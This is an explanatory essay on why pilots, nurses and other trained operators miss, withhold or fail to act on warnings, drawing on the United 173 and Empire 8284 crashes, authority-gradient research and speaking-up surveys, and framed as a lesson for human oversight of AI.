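# Why skilled operators miss warnings: deference, silence and lost shared awareness, and what they mean for human oversight of AI

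## How a warning is missed by people trained to catch it

Pilots, surgeons, air traffic controllers and other trained operators sometimes fail to act on a warning from a colleague or a machine. Specialists in human factors, the study of how people work with equipment and with one another, have investigated the reasons since at least the 1970s. Some reasons involve rank, as when a junior defers to a senior, keeps quiet, or speaks up and gets no useful response. Others involve attention or equipment, as when team members trust an automatic system too much or no longer understand the situation in the same way. These reasons also matter for human oversight of AI, in which a person is assigned to watch an AI system and correct, override or stop it, because that person must also notice a warning and act on it in time.

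### United Airlines Flight 173

On 28 December 1978 a United Airlines DC-8 with 189 people on board ran out of fuel and crashed in a suburb of Portland, Oregon, about six nautical miles from the airport. Ten people died and 23 were seriously injured. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, set out the facts in *United Airlines, Inc., McDonnell-Douglas, DC-8-61, Portland, Oregon* (1979).

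As the crew lowered the landing gear, a corroded joint pulled apart and the right main gear dropped freely. The crew felt a thump and a yaw to the right. The fall also disabled the switch that signals the gear's position to the cockpit, so only the nose gear's green light came on. At 17:12 the crew told the controllers that they had a gear problem and would stay at 5,000 feet. They had about 13,334 pounds of fuel and the engines were burning about 220 pounds a minute, which left about an hour of flying.

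They spent that hour on sensible work. The flight engineer checked the mechanical indicators on the wings, which showed both main gears down and locked. The captain talked to the airline's maintenance staff, then had the flight attendants prepare the cabin for an evacuation. He gave them no deadline, although the flight manual required one, and he told the company he would not hurry them. The NTSB judged that he could have tried to land as soon as the call to maintenance ended, about 30 minutes before the crash.

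Fuel came up repeatedly, and AVweb's *Close-Up*, a reprint of the NTSB report, gives the remarks with their clock times. The last column below is the stated fuel divided by 220.

| Time | Remark about fuel | Minutes left |
|---|---|---|
| 17:40 | Captain to the company: about 7,000 lb | 32 |
| 17:46 | Flight engineer, asked by the first officer: 5,000 lb | 23 |
| 17:48 | Captain, asked by the first officer: "Five" | 23 |
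| 17:56 | Flight engineer, asked by the first officer: 4,000 lb | 18 |
| 18:02 | Flight engineer to the captain: "about three on the fuel and that's it" | 14 |

The plainest warning came at 17:50, though it included no fuel figure. The captain asked for landing data based on another fifteen minutes in the air, and the flight engineer answered that fifteen minutes would "really run us low on fuel here". A minute later the captain had him tell the company that they would land with about 4,000 pounds of fuel. They had 5,000 pounds at 17:49 and would burn at least 3,000 by the agreed landing time of 18:05, so landing then with 4,000 was already impossible.

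At 18:01, with the airport about five miles away, the first officer accepted a controller's turn that took them away from it, and nobody objected. When the flight engineer reported 3,000 pounds of fuel, the captain said "Okay" and moved on to discussing which pumps to switch off if the landing gear collapsed on touchdown. At 18:06 the cabin was ready, and the captain announced that they were going in to land. At almost the same moment, an engine began to fail. The first officer told him twice, and both times the captain asked why. The first officer answered, "Fuel." The captain only then requested clearance for an approach, with the plane 19 miles from the airport.

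The NTSB put the probable cause on the captain, who neither monitored the fuel properly nor responded properly to what his crew told him about it. It listed as a contributing cause that the other two men failed either to grasp how critical the fuel state was or to get their concern across. The investigators leaned towards the first explanation, reasoning that if the crew had understood, someone would have mentioned the time left, and nobody did. The flight engineer's puzzlement when the engine died ("Five thousand in there...but we lost it") fits that reading. But the NTSB also raised another possible explanation for the silence, that a captain's stature can pressure a subordinate into keeping an opinion to himself.

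Later writers have been less careful, making two claims that the recording does not settle. A passage on crew training that someone inserted among the findings on AVweb's page says the first officer "knew the aircraft was low on fuel". *The Evolution of Crew Resource Management Training in Commercial Aviation* (Helmreich, Merritt and Wilhelm, 1999) says the flight engineer lacked assertiveness. The uncertainty matters because teaching people to speak up does little good if they have not seen the danger.

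### Who does what in a cockpit

The captain commands the aircraft, and the first officer is the second pilot. A DC-8 also had a flight engineer, or second officer, who managed the aircraft's systems. One of the two pilots is the pilot flying, who controls the aircraft, and the other is the pilot monitoring, who watches, cross-checks and calls out deviations. The captain can take either role. At Portland the first officer was flying, which left the captain free to become absorbed in the landing gear.

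The NTSB described the first officer's main responsibility as monitoring the captain, and wanted the flight engineer to monitor them both. It valued the two men as redundancy, the engineering term for backup parts that take over when one fails. United's operations manual told any crew member who noticed a departure from safe practice to advise the captain immediately. But while all three worked on the landing gear, apparently no one was specifically assigned to watch the fuel.

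The three men also differed widely in experience. The captain had 27,638 flight hours, the first officer 5,209, and the flight engineer 3,895 in that role. *McDonnell Douglas DC-8-61*, an account of the crash by the US Federal Aviation Administration, suggests that this gap may have made the two junior men readier to rely on the captain and slower to question him. This is only a possibility, because flight hours don't show what either man was thinking.

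### From cue to action

For a warning to prevent harm, several things have to happen in order. A cue appears, such as a gauge reading or a lamp. Someone notices it and understands what it means for the next few minutes. That person tells whoever can act on it. The listener takes the concern seriously and acts in time.

Each step depends on the ones before it. The chance that the whole chain holds is therefore the product of the chances of its links, each taken on the condition that the earlier links held. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a cue has appeared. The chance that someone notices it is 0.9, that he understands it 0.9, that he voices it 0.6, that the listener heeds it 0.7, and that action then comes in time 0.9:

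0.9 × 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.9 ≈ 0.31

Three of the five links are good and none is hopeless, but this imaginary crew misses about seven warnings in ten. Raising the chance that the junior speaks up from 0.6 to 0.9 raises the crew's chance of catching a warning to 0.46. Making it certain that the junior speaks up raises that chance only to 0.51, because the senior still heeds the junior only seven times in ten. Even with every link at 0.9, the crew would miss about 41 per cent of warnings.

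Real crews usually get more than one chance. If the invented crew had four independent chances, the probability that at least one succeeded would be about 0.77. But the chances at Portland were not independent. The same preoccupation with the landing gear was present every time fuel came up, and whatever made the remark at 17:50 fail was still present at 18:02. When one cause weakens every attempt, repetition helps much less than it would if the attempts were independent.

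The NTSB found that the fuel gauges on Flight 173 had been accurate, and the crew noticed the readings, since they read them aloud. They then needed to convert pounds of fuel into minutes of flight, but nobody does this aloud on the cockpit recording. The crew raised the issue of fuel mostly through questions and bare numbers. The captain acknowledged the numbers and kept to his plan. By the time he turned for the airport, eight minutes before the crash, the plane had too little fuel left to reach it.

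The links appear in this order for ease of analysis, but they affect one another. For example, *Safety voice and safety listening during aviation accidents* (Noort, Reader and Gillespie, 2021) summarises earlier research in which juniors spoke up less, or later, when their leaders listened badly. An account of situation awareness (perceiving what is happening, understanding it and projecting what comes next) would split the early links into more steps.

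### What "automation" covers

Automation covers equipment that does quite different jobs. An autopilot holds a height or follows a route. An alarm stays silent until a measurement crosses a limit, and operators come to treat its silence as information too. A decision aid offers a recommendation or a forecast and leaves the decision to a person. An AI model can serve as a decision aid, such as when it suggests a diagnosis, or as an agent that carries out a series of steps by itself. In the chain from cue to action, an alarm supplies the cue, a decision aid supplies some of the understanding, and an autopilot or an agent takes the action.

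The DC-8 had modest versions of two of these. Its feed-pump lights came on when about 5,000 pounds of usable fuel remained; the captain saw them blink at 17:49 and remarked that this was about right. It also had a computer printout that predicted fuel use between points on the route, so the crew could compare the forecast with the gauge. The captain later said that a discrepancy on the way to Portland would have led to "some discussion of it". But the printout didn't cover the unplanned hour of circling, so the crew lost the routine that would have prompted the comparison when they most needed it.

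### Where the evidence comes from, and what it can show

Aviation and medicine supply most of the evidence on missed warnings, for practical reasons. Airliners carry voice and data recorders, independent agencies investigate accidents, and full-flight simulators let researchers put many crews through the same emergency. The Flight 173 investigators transcribed the whole voice tape and checked the crew's fuel figures against separate calculations of fuel burn by the manufacturer and the airline. Few operating theatres have anything like a cockpit recorder, but medicine has strong hierarchies and its own simulators, and hospitals routinely count complications and deaths.

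An accident report can establish who said what, when, and with what instruments in view. That is enough to prove that a certain kind of failure happens, but not to show how often, because nobody writes a report when a casual remark about fuel prompts the captain to land immediately. Collecting many accident reports does not solve this problem. Noort and colleagues assembled 172 cockpit transcripts with 14,128 turns of conversation, which can reveal how crews talk when danger is real, but they left out normal flights and close calls, so their data cannot show how often a spoken warning prevents an accident.

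Surveys can uncover concerns that pilots never voiced and that cockpit recorders therefore could not capture. The Flight Safety Foundation describes a study of 249 British airline pilots in which nearly 40 per cent of first officers said they had held back safety concerns from their captains more than once. Their reasons included avoiding conflict and deferring to the captain's experience. This is good evidence that holding back is common among first officers, but it does not show on what share of flights it happens, and it relies on what pilots remember and are willing to admit.

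To establish cause, researchers have to change one thing and observe the result. NASA's *A simulator study of the interaction of pilot workload with errors* put airline crews through a full simulated flight at two levels of workload. Crews varied widely, but on average they made more errors when the workload was higher. In a separate paper, the psychologist Robert Helmreich argued that assessing a full crew on a full mission yields the most valuable information about how personality and situation affect its performance. But crews in a simulator are in no danger, and Noort and colleagues point out that real hazards may provoke stronger and different reactions. They also note that effects found in controlled settings sometimes change size, or even direction, in the field.

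A field trial avoids that objection by introducing a change in some real workplaces and comparing them with others. In aviation, however, crashes are so rare that Helmreich and colleagues conclude the accident rate will never give strong evidence about a training programme over any finite period. Incident reports are more plentiful, but pilots file them voluntarily, so the true number of incidents is unknown. Simulator checks show what crews can do while an examiner is grading them. The researchers therefore prefer to put observers on ordinary flights where the crew's licences are not at stake, though this measures behaviour rather than safety.

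All of this evidence, especially accident reports, is open to hindsight bias. Once people know an outcome, they judge it to have been more foreseeable than it was. The NTSB wrote that the crew "should have been aware" of the fuel problem and that fuel exhaustion was "predictable". It was predictable to anyone who knew which of the hour's many topics would matter. Readers of the transcript know this and notice the fuel remarks at once, but the crew heard them among exchanges about brakes, circuit breakers, nervous passengers and evacuation signals.

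The bias can distort the analysis too. The NTSB concluded that an accident became inevitable around 18:01, when the crew turned away from the airport. But a minute later the plane was about five miles from the airport with about fourteen minutes of fuel, and at its speed of around 170 knots it could cover that distance in less than two minutes. Even with the turns needed to line up with the runway, an approach begun then would probably have succeeded. The NTSB treated what this crew went on to do as inevitable. It would be fairer to examine what each person could see and hear at a given moment, and whether crews who land safely let similar remarks pass.

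### How the accident led to crew resource management

In June 1979 the NTSB asked the FAA to have airlines teach "participative management for captains and assertiveness training for other cockpit crewmembers". That training is better suited to getting warnings voiced and heeded than to helping a crew who may never have converted pounds of fuel into minutes of flight. The NTSB addressed that problem more simply in its analysis, saying that a crew dealing with a malfunction must divide the other duties among its members.

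Team training for flight crews predated the crash. According to the Flight Safety Foundation (1995), the US military developed it in the 1950s, and Pan American began "crew concept training" in the 1970s after a series of accidents in the Pacific. KLM and United itself started cockpit management courses at around the same time. The FAA says an earlier crash also encouraged team training. In 1972, the crew of Eastern Air Lines Flight 401 were busy with a faulty landing-gear light and failed to notice that they were descending into the Florida Everglades.

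The Portland crash made these efforts more urgent and gave them a clear example. NASA, which had been studying the causes of airline accidents, held an industry workshop in 1979, where the training was named cockpit resource management (CRM). "Cockpit" later became "crew". United started the first comprehensive American programme in 1981. According to Helmreich and colleagues, it closely followed a corporate management course and had pilots diagnose their own managerial style in intensive seminars. Some pilots dismissed such courses as "charm school". The training was clearly popular with airlines, but whether it makes flying safer proved much harder to establish.

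## Deferring to a superior who is wrong

The two junior men at Portland may not have understood how little time they had left. Thirty years later, the first officer of a cargo plane approaching Lubbock, Texas, did realise that the landing was going wrong. She survived and later told investigators why she went along with it.

### Empire Airlines Flight 8284

Before dawn on 27 January 2009, an ATR 42 turboprop carrying freight for FedEx descended towards Lubbock through freezing drizzle. The first officer was flying with the autopilot on, and the captain was monitoring. This account follows the NTSB's *Crash During Approach to Landing, Empire Airlines Flight 8284* (2011).

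At 04:34 the first officer called for flaps, the panels that extend from the wings so that a plane can fly more slowly. The left flaps came out partway and the right ones stayed in. The plane did not slow as she expected, so she cut the power. About 40 seconds after the fault began, the captain remarked that they had no flaps. They were 1,400 feet above the ground. Their training clearly called for them to go around (abandon the landing and climb away) and then work through a checklist. Instead the captain took a flashlight and checked the circuit breakers behind her seat. Neither pilot kept track of the airspeed, which fell from 160 knots to 125, below the 143-knot minimum for flying in ice without flaps.

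At 04:35:30 the stick shaker went off, rattling the control column to warn that the wings were close to stalling, or losing lift. This also disconnected the autopilot, so she began flying by hand, pressing hard on the rudder pedals to counter the uneven flaps. She knew company policy required a go-around after this warning. Ten seconds later she asked, "should I go around?" The captain said no and told her to keep descending. When she said in a strained voice that they were getting close, he offered to finish the approach and she accepted.

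At 500 feet the stick shaker went off again, and an automated voice called for them to pull up. Either warning required full power at once, but the captain kept the engines at low power for about 15 more seconds. The plane hit the ground short of the runway 47 seconds after her question. He was seriously injured and she had minor injuries. The NTSB concluded that the plane could have landed safely at the right speed, and that a go-around would probably have prevented the accident.

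She told investigators that asking was her way of saying, "without stepping on toes", that she wanted to go around. When the captain refused, she assumed he had a good reason. After he took the controls, she was still worried but said nothing. She felt she should have called for a go-around again and did not know why she hadn't.

The captain seems to have been approachable. The first officer said she could speak up to him. He asked for her opinion, and at the start of their trip he had told her to say so if she saw him do anything wrong. Another pilot, however, told investigators that he sometimes cut corners and was easily agitated. The first officer also did not need his permission to go around. Under Empire's handbook, the pilot flying was supposed to call "go around" and begin the manoeuvre, and she was flying when she asked her question. Once he took over, her position was weaker, because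 the handbook did not specify whether the pilot monitoring could make that call.

### The authority gradient and three explanations for it

The NTSB attributed her silence partly to a steep authority gradient, along with her minimal training in assertiveness and the captain's quick dismissal of her question. The human factors specialist Elwyn Edwards introduced the idea of a gradient across the cockpit in the 1970s. The gradient is the difference in rank, experience or perceived expertise between team members, and a steep one makes it hard for juniors to question seniors. At Lubbock the captain had 13,935 flight hours, including 2,052 in the ATR 42, while the first officer had 2,109, including 130 in the ATR 42. He had flown in icy regions for 30 years, and colleagues called him a "guru". She had little experience of ice.

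A gradient describes the gap between two people but doesn't explain why the junior one gives way. Obedience is one possible reason. In the early 1960s the psychologist Stanley Milgram instructed volunteers to give a stranger what they believed were increasingly strong electric shocks. In the best-known version, 26 of 40 continued to the highest setting, many in obvious distress. Milgram thought that people who accept an authority come to see themselves as carrying out its wishes and no longer feel responsible for the result. Eugen Tarnow, writing in the *Journal of Aviation/Aerospace Education & Research*, compared cockpit errors to the behaviour of Milgram's volunteers. He argued that first officers might prevent up to 20 per cent of airplane accidents by monitoring and challenging captains better. The comparison is weakened by a difference in risk, because Milgram's volunteers were in no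 physical danger, while a first officer who obeys a fatal order is likely to die with the captain.

Another possibility is status generalisation, in which people assume that a higher-ranked person is better at almost everything. Psych Safety's *Status and Cockpit Dynamics* summarises a 1998 experiment in which Milanovich, Driskell and colleagues tested this with student aviators. The students read identical biographies of two colleagues, one labelled "pilot" and the other "copilot", and rated the pilot higher on competence, intelligence, leadership, verbal ability and even teaching ability, which has little to do with a pilot's rank. This is good evidence that the label alone changes people's judgements. But the students were rating strangers on paper, so the experiment cannot show how large the effect is between two people flying together.

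The third explanation is that a junior who gives way may be making a reasonable inference, because a captain with more than six times the flight hours will usually be right when the two disagree.

These explanations predict different things:

| Explanation | Juniors should defer most when | They should defer less when |
|---|---|---|
| Obedience | The senior is present and gives a direct order | The senior is absent, or other people refuse |
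| Status generalisation | Rank is obvious, even if it has no bearing on the problem | Rank is hidden, or the junior outranks the listener |
| Reasonable inference | The senior has the better record on this kind of problem | The senior has clearly not seen the evidence |

Reasonable inference could explain why the first officer trusted that the captain had a good reason. It doesn't explain her later silence as well, because she was still worried and thought afterwards that she should have spoken. Obedience or status would explain it better. But only 37 seconds passed between the captain taking control and the impact, so surprise or a high workload could also have kept her quiet. An interview after a crash can't settle the question, because people often don't know why they failed to do something.

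Copilots may also stay quiet out of habit. In *Dyads and Triads at 35,000 Feet* (1984), H. Clayton Foushee suggested that copilots learn to keep quiet around intimidating captains and then do the same with approachable ones. He quoted a copilot who had been slow to correct a captain climbing through his assigned altitude. The copilot called this captain approachable and said he had "no real reason to hold back". He blamed a bad habit, which he thought many copilots shared, of double-checking everything before speaking up. If Foushee is right, a friendly captain can't undo this habit simply by inviting questions at the start of a trip.

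### When it makes sense to defer

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a first officer is right 80 per cent of the time about whether a go-around is needed, the captain is right 95 per cent of the time, and their mistakes are independent. When they disagree, one of them is right. The chance that the captain is right and the first officer wrong is 0.95 × 0.20 = 0.19, and the chance of the reverse is 0.05 × 0.80 = 0.04. They therefore disagree 23 per cent of the time, and the captain is right in about 83 per cent of those disagreements (0.19 / 0.23), so the first officer has good reason to believe him.

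Suppose the captain has missed the cue that worries the first officer, so his answer is right only half the time. The chance that he is right and she is wrong becomes 0.50 × 0.20 = 0.10, and the chance that she is right and he is wrong becomes 0.50 × 0.80 = 0.40, so he is right in only 20 per cent of their disagreements. He is as experienced as before, but he isn't applying that experience to the relevant facts. In practice, a first officer often can't tell whether the captain has missed the cue. With these numbers, believing him makes sense only if, before he answers, there is at least a two-thirds chance that he has taken in the same evidence as she has.

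At Lubbock there were reasons to doubt that he had. He had turned from the instruments to look at the circuit breakers and had not heard the autopilot disconnect. After refusing the go-around, he was surprised to see that she was flying by hand. If she had told him that the autopilot was off and the speed was well below the minimum, instead of asking only for his decision, he would have had to judge the facts that worried her.

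The consequences of each mistake also matter. In the first example, there is still a 17 per cent chance that the captain is wrong. An unnecessary go-around usually wastes some time and fuel, whereas failing to make a necessary one can destroy the plane. With these odds, going around is the better choice if a crash is more than about five times as bad as an unnecessary go-around, and it is far worse than that. So a first officer can accept that the captain is probably right and still insist on going around.

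Going around has its own risks, and the Lubbock captain said he continued because he was worried about the ice and the flaps. The NTSB did not accept this as a good reason. A climb to 6,000 feet would have taken the plane into warmer air, where the crew could have dealt with the flaps.

Airlines can write rules that account for this difference in consequences. The Conversation's *How does the cockpit pecking order impact decision-making during the final approach?*, an article by a researcher in the field, explains that the crew must go around if either pilot calls for it, whatever that pilot's rank. Under this rule, a junior pilot doesn't have to win an argument close to the ground. Even so, the article reports that first officers call for go-arounds less often than captains do.

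### Experiments with captains who fail or take risks

In a 1971 study by Harper, Kidera and Cullen at a major airline, captains subtly pretended to become incapacitated at a point chosen in advance during a simulated final approach in bad weather. Foushee reports that about 25 per cent of these simulated flights hit the ground because the first officers did not take control.

A general reluctance to displace an authority might explain the result, but obedience to a command can't, because the captains gave the first officers no dangerous order. The first officers may also have been slow to notice the problem. A subtly incapacitated captain looks much like one who is concentrating, and the published percentage does not separate first officers who missed the problem from those who saw it and held back. To isolate the effect of rank, researchers would also need to test captains monitoring first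 officers who faked the same incapacity.

A practical obstacle may also have kept copilots from taking over. Besco (1990), in *Subtle Incapacitation of Pilots*, pointed out that everyone understands a captain who says "I've got it", but copilots had no universally accepted procedure for taking over from a captain. He wanted airlines to give them a series of steps to rehearse. He also praised a long-standing American Airlines rule that first officers must always warn the captain of danger, however often he ignored them. The rule protected them from punishment for speaking, but the captain could still disregard what they said.

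The figure of one in four is best read as evidence about first officers around 1970, because pilots have since had more practice. According to the *Manual of Civil Aviation Medicine*, a British airline's medical director reported in 1984 on more than 1,300 subtle incapacitations staged during routine simulator checks. *Are there two pilots in the cockpit?*, a 2018 article about cockpit hierarchy, argues that a new study would be unlikely to produce such worrying results.

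*Hierarchy in the cockpit* (Fabre et al., 2022) describes an experiment that separates the effect of a captain's presence from the effect of his decision. Student pilots near the end of their training judged whether to land or go around in situations with four levels of risk, both alone and with a captain who chose to land in all but the most extreme cases. When working with him, they made one decision before learning his choice and another afterwards. Psych Safety's *Hierarchy in the Cockpit*, a summary of the paper, reports 17 students and 50 scenarios. The captain flew the Airbus A380, and the researchers had him meet each student in uniform to emphasise his status.

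In moderately risky situations, the students chose to land more often as soon as they were paired with the captain, before they knew what he would do. The researchers suggest that the students wanted to look competent. In highly risky situations, the students became more willing to land after hearing that he would. This shift was larger among students who thought he had more authority, but it was not clearly related to how trustworthy they thought he was.

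That last result is at most weak evidence against reasonable inference. People who defer because they trust someone's judgement should defer more when they trust him more, and the correlation with trustworthiness was only 0.109. But with only 17 people, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.4 to nearly 0.6. Trustworthiness is also different from skill. A student might think the captain no more honest than anyone else and still believe, correctly, that a risky landing is safer with an A380 captain on board. According to Psych Safety, the students always worked alone first, so practice could also explain some of the change.

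Simple obedience doesn't easily explain another finding, that some students still insisted on landing when the captain called for a go-around in extremely risky situations. Fabre and colleagues think those students overestimated their own skill.

### What accident counts and surveys add

The NTSB's *A Review of Flightcrew-Involved, Major Accidents of U.S. Air Carriers* (1994) examined 37 accidents between 1978 and 1990, including Portland, that the Board had blamed at least partly on the crew. The investigators identified 302 errors. In 31 of the 37 accidents, a crew member had failed to monitor or challenge a colleague's error. The error that most often went unchallenged was a captain's failure to take an action the situation called for, as happened at Lubbock.

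The figure of 31 out of 37 is weak evidence of deference, although people often cite it as a measure, because it would be high whatever kept the pilots from correcting the mistakes. When one pilot's mistake leads to a crash, the other pilot has usually missed it or failed to get it corrected. Accident reports leave out the crews who caught their mistakes in time. The category also combines pilots who noticed nothing with pilots who noticed and kept quiet, and only the second group could have been deferring.

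The study also found that the captain was flying in more than 80 per cent of the accidents. This suggests that having the junior pilot monitor the senior one is riskier, but only if captains fly a smaller share of ordinary flights. If captains and first officers took equal turns, 80 per cent would mean that flights with the captain at the controls had four times the accident rate. If captains flew 70 per cent of the time, the ratio would be about 1.7, and at 80 per cent there would be no difference. Captains may also choose to fly the harder approaches, which would raise their share of accidents regardless of who was monitoring. Two other findings also need to be compared with ordinary flights before they can be interpreted as risks. More than half of the first officers were in their first year in that role, and 11 of the 15 pairs with known histories were on their first day together.

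Other comparisons give mixed evidence. The NTSB cites a review of US Navy mishaps in the 1980s in which crews whose members differed by at least one rank made 21 per cent more errors than crews of equal rank. That is consistent with differences in rank causing errors, but the junior members of the unequal crews may also have been less skilled. The Flight Safety Foundation describes a review that cited a 2010 study in which captains and first officers were equally unlikely to challenge errors by the pilot monitoring. If senior people also let errors pass, some of what looks like deference must have another cause.

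The survey in which British first officers admitted holding back concerns is better evidence that silence can be deliberate. The NTSB traces it to a 1983 conference paper, when team training for crews was still new, so it may not describe first officers today. The pilots' reasons also support more than one explanation for their silence. Those who deferred to a captain's experience could have reasonably inferred that he was right, but wanting to avoid conflict has nothing to do with whether he was.

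### Nurses and residents

The best-known hospital experiment on deference found a far higher rate of deference than the cockpit studies. In 1966 the psychiatrist Charles Hofling and his colleagues had a stranger phone 22 nurses, say he was a doctor, and order 20 milligrams of an unfamiliar drug for a patient. The label gave a maximum daily dose of 10 milligrams, and hospital rules barred nurses from taking such orders by phone. Twenty-one of the nurses were on their way to give the drug, which was a harmless placebo, when an observer stopped them. When the researchers described the situation to 12 other nurses, 10 said they would have refused, which is a reason to be careful with surveys that ask people what they would do.

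Steven Rank and Cardell Jacobson got nearly the opposite result in 1977. The order in their experiment was for an excessive dose of Valium, a drug the nurses knew well. It came in the name of a doctor they knew, and they were free to talk to colleagues. Only 2 of 18 nurses prepared to give the dose.

Obedience alone doesn't explain this, because a familiar doctor should have at least as much authority as a stranger on the phone. The nurses' knowledge of Valium is a more likely explanation. Nurses can suppose that a doctor knows something the label leaves out when they have never heard of the drug, but that is hard to believe about a drug they give regularly. Being able to consult others probably also helped the nurses refuse. In one of Milgram's variations, only 4 of 40 volunteers went to the highest setting after two apparent fellow volunteers had refused. But Rank and Jacobson changed several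 conditions at once, and a decade had passed, so nobody can say how much each change contributed.

Simulations with junior doctors show how these motives can mix. In *Facing hierarchy*, Garber, Posner and colleagues (2022) put eight obstetrics residents (doctors in specialist training) in charge of a simulated labour. The baby's heart trace showed that an urgent caesarean section was needed. A more senior resident, secretly following a script, played the supervising physician and refused to act.

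In interviews afterwards, one resident wondered whether he or she was "actually wrong", since residents are still learning. Another worried about getting a job. Several described passing responsibility upwards, much as Milgram would have expected. One said it was a resident's job to inform the supervisor, who then took responsibility for the decision to wait. Others felt the patient was their own responsibility and were prepared to move her to surgery without the supervisor's agreement. Eight interviews can't show how common each reaction is, but they suggest that people can doubt themselves, fear the consequences and hand over responsibility within the same few minutes. Training that addresses only one of these may therefore not be enough.

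### Gradients that are too flat or inverted

Reducing the gap between senior and junior staff does not always help. Garber and colleagues cite an earlier simulation in which anaesthesia residents struggled to challenge a supervisor's mistake in both steep and flat hierarchies. Emergencies may also need one person to decide quickly. *Are there two pilots in the cockpit?* gives the 2009 landing on the Hudson River as an example of hierarchy working well. It blames a lack of hierarchy for that year's crash of an Air France flight from Rio to Paris, which had two first officers at the controls. These are two individual cases chosen for their outcomes, so they illustrate the argument but do not test it.

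An authority gradient can also be inverted, with the junior person effectively in charge. Aviation Week's *Being a Better Captain, Part 2* describes this as a captain ceding all authority. On 3 December 1990, a DC-9 at Detroit taxied onto an active runway in low visibility, and a Boeing 727 taking off struck it. The NTSB attributed the collision partly to "a virtual reversal of roles by the DC-9 pilots", and also faulted the airport's signs, markings and lights. Like the first officer at Lubbock, a captain who relies on a first officer this way cannot tell from the other pilot's confidence whether that pilot has seen the danger.

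## Deciding whether to voice a doubt, and how plainly

A first officer can believe that the captain is probably right and still have a doubt worth mentioning. Keeping quiet about it is a decision, even if people make it in a second or two and can't explain it afterwards. The decision depends on how likely the doubt is to be right, what speaking up would achieve and what the speaker would risk by doing so.

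### A simple comparison

Let p be the chance that the doubt is right, q the chance that speaking changes the outcome if it is, H the harm avoided, and C the social cost to the speaker, such as embarrassment or a damaged relationship. Speaking is worthwhile for that person if:

p × q × H > C

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a nurse sees a 5 per cent chance that a surgeon is making a serious mistake and a 30 per cent chance that speaking up would prevent the resulting harm. The harm is 1,000 on an arbitrary scale, and the downside of speaking up is 20. The expected benefit is 0.05 × 0.3 × 1,000 = 15, which is less than 20, so the nurse stays silent. Now suppose the surgeon asks everyone at the start to point out problems, which raises the chance of preventing the harm to 60 per cent and cuts the downside to 5. The expected benefit is now 30, which is more than 5, so the nurse speaks up.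 With these numbers, either change alone would have been enough.

The invitation also means the nurse can be less sure before speaking. The minimum chance of being right that makes a doubt worth voicing falls from 6.7 per cent (20 / 300) to 0.8 per cent (5 / 600). A leader who invites doubts should therefore expect to hear more that turn out to be wrong.

The nurse bears the social consequences of speaking up, while the patient gets most of the benefit. If a needless question takes the team only a few seconds, a loss of perhaps 1 on the same scale, the team is better off hearing the doubt in both cases. Staying silent can therefore make sense for the nurse even when it is bad for the patient.

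Waiting another minute may show whether the doubt is right, but it also leaves less time to act. For a possible loss of 1,000 units, if the probability that the doubt is right rises from 0.05 to 0.5 while the probability that speaking up would prevent the loss falls from 0.3 to 0.02, the expected benefit of speaking up drops from 15 units to 10.

Some clinicians describe the choice between speaking up and staying silent as a trade-off, though nobody calculates it numerically during an operation. For *Trade-offs between voice and silence*, Schwappach and Gehring (2014) interviewed 32 doctors and nurses from seven Swiss cancer units about times when they had worried about a patient's safety. The interviewers avoided words like "trade-off", but several clinicians used that word or spoke of weighing risks and benefits.

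### Doubting one's own judgement

People who notice something wrong may not trust what they saw. Earl Wiener of the University of Miami and a colleague studied flight attendants who had to decide whether to take safety information to the pilots. Some doubted that the information was accurate or important. Others feared a rebuke or misunderstood the "sterile cockpit" rule, which limits conversation during critical stages of flight.

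Other people's silence can make such doubts stronger. Snow was building up on the wings of Air Ontario Flight 1363 before it crashed on take-off from Dryden, Ontario, in 1989. The Flight Safety Foundation's magazine, ASW (2012), reports that several passengers, the flight attendants and two of the airline's captains travelling as passengers had noticed the snow. The flight attendants were reluctant to tell the pilots that passengers wanted the wings de-iced. A flight attendant could reasonably suppose that the pilots already knew, or that an off-duty captain would speak up if the snow were dangerous. But if everyone reasons this way, a hazard may go unreported even when many people have seen it.

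Experience seems to matter most when the evidence is unclear. Toy, Daly Guris and colleagues (2019), in *Development of a scale to measure intrapersonal factors influencing speaking up*, asked 62 anaesthetists how likely they were to speak up about poor care during an operation. In the scenario where respondents were "not sure" that it would harm the patient, fully qualified specialists gave a higher likelihood than final-year residents did. Where respondents were "pretty sure", the researchers found no significant difference by seniority. Only 11 of the 62 were specialists, so the study could easily have missed a difference in the second case.

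In *Speaking up for patient safety by hospital-based health care professionals*, Okuyama, Wagner and Bijnen (2014) reviewed 26 studies and found that the clarity of the situation was an important influence on whether staff spoke up. This is a problem for safety because a warning is most useful early, when the situation is usually least clear.

### Futility and fear

The management researcher Elizabeth Morrison proposed that employees judge whether speaking up will work and whether it is safe for them before they do it. These judgements correspond to q and C respectively. She and Frances Milliken described a "climate of silence", in which colleagues share the belief that raising problems is not worth the effort and is dangerous.

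The organisational researchers James Detert and Amy Edmondson argued that many employees follow unstated rules about speaking to a boss, such as having solid evidence first and never embarrassing the boss in public. People pick up these rules over years and apply them to leaders they hardly know, so a new and welcoming captain may still meet silence. Schwappach and Gehring point out that these beliefs may or may not be accurate.

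The most common barrier to speaking up varies between workplaces. In *Speaking up or remaining silent about patient safety concerns in rehabilitation*, staff most often named the belief that speaking up would be ineffective (38 per cent), ahead of the other person's unpredictable reaction (25 per cent). In a Korean survey, *Adaptation and validation of a Korean version of the speaking up about patient safety questionnaire*, fear of a negative reaction came first, at 41 per cent. Promising not to punish people for speaking up does little to encourage staff who think that nothing will change.

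The largest airline survey of the subject found both motives. In *Silence that may kill*, Bienefeld and Grote (2012) asked 1,751 crew members of a European airline about times they could have spoken up about safety, and the crew reported staying silent on half of them. A blog digest of the study, *Speaking Up?* (2017), lists the results by role. Its rates average 52 per cent when weighted by the number of people in each role, which is consistent with the published total.

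| Role | How often they said they spoke up | Most common reasons for one remembered silence |
|---|---|---|
| Captain | 87% | Damaging a relationship (53%); negative impact on others (24%) |
| First officer | 31% | Damaging a relationship (43%); futility (33%) |
| Purser (head of cabin crew) | 28% | Safety conflicting with efficiency (70%); punishment (67%) |
| Flight attendant | 58% | Punishment (81%); futility (51%) |

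The captains' figure is hard to interpret, because the researchers defined speaking up as addressing someone of higher status, and a captain has no superior on board. The low figure for pursers is more surprising, since they outrank the flight attendants, but pursers deal with the captain directly and also have to keep the service running. Seventy per cent of pursers said safety had seemed to conflict with efficiency, compared with 29 per cent of flight attendants.

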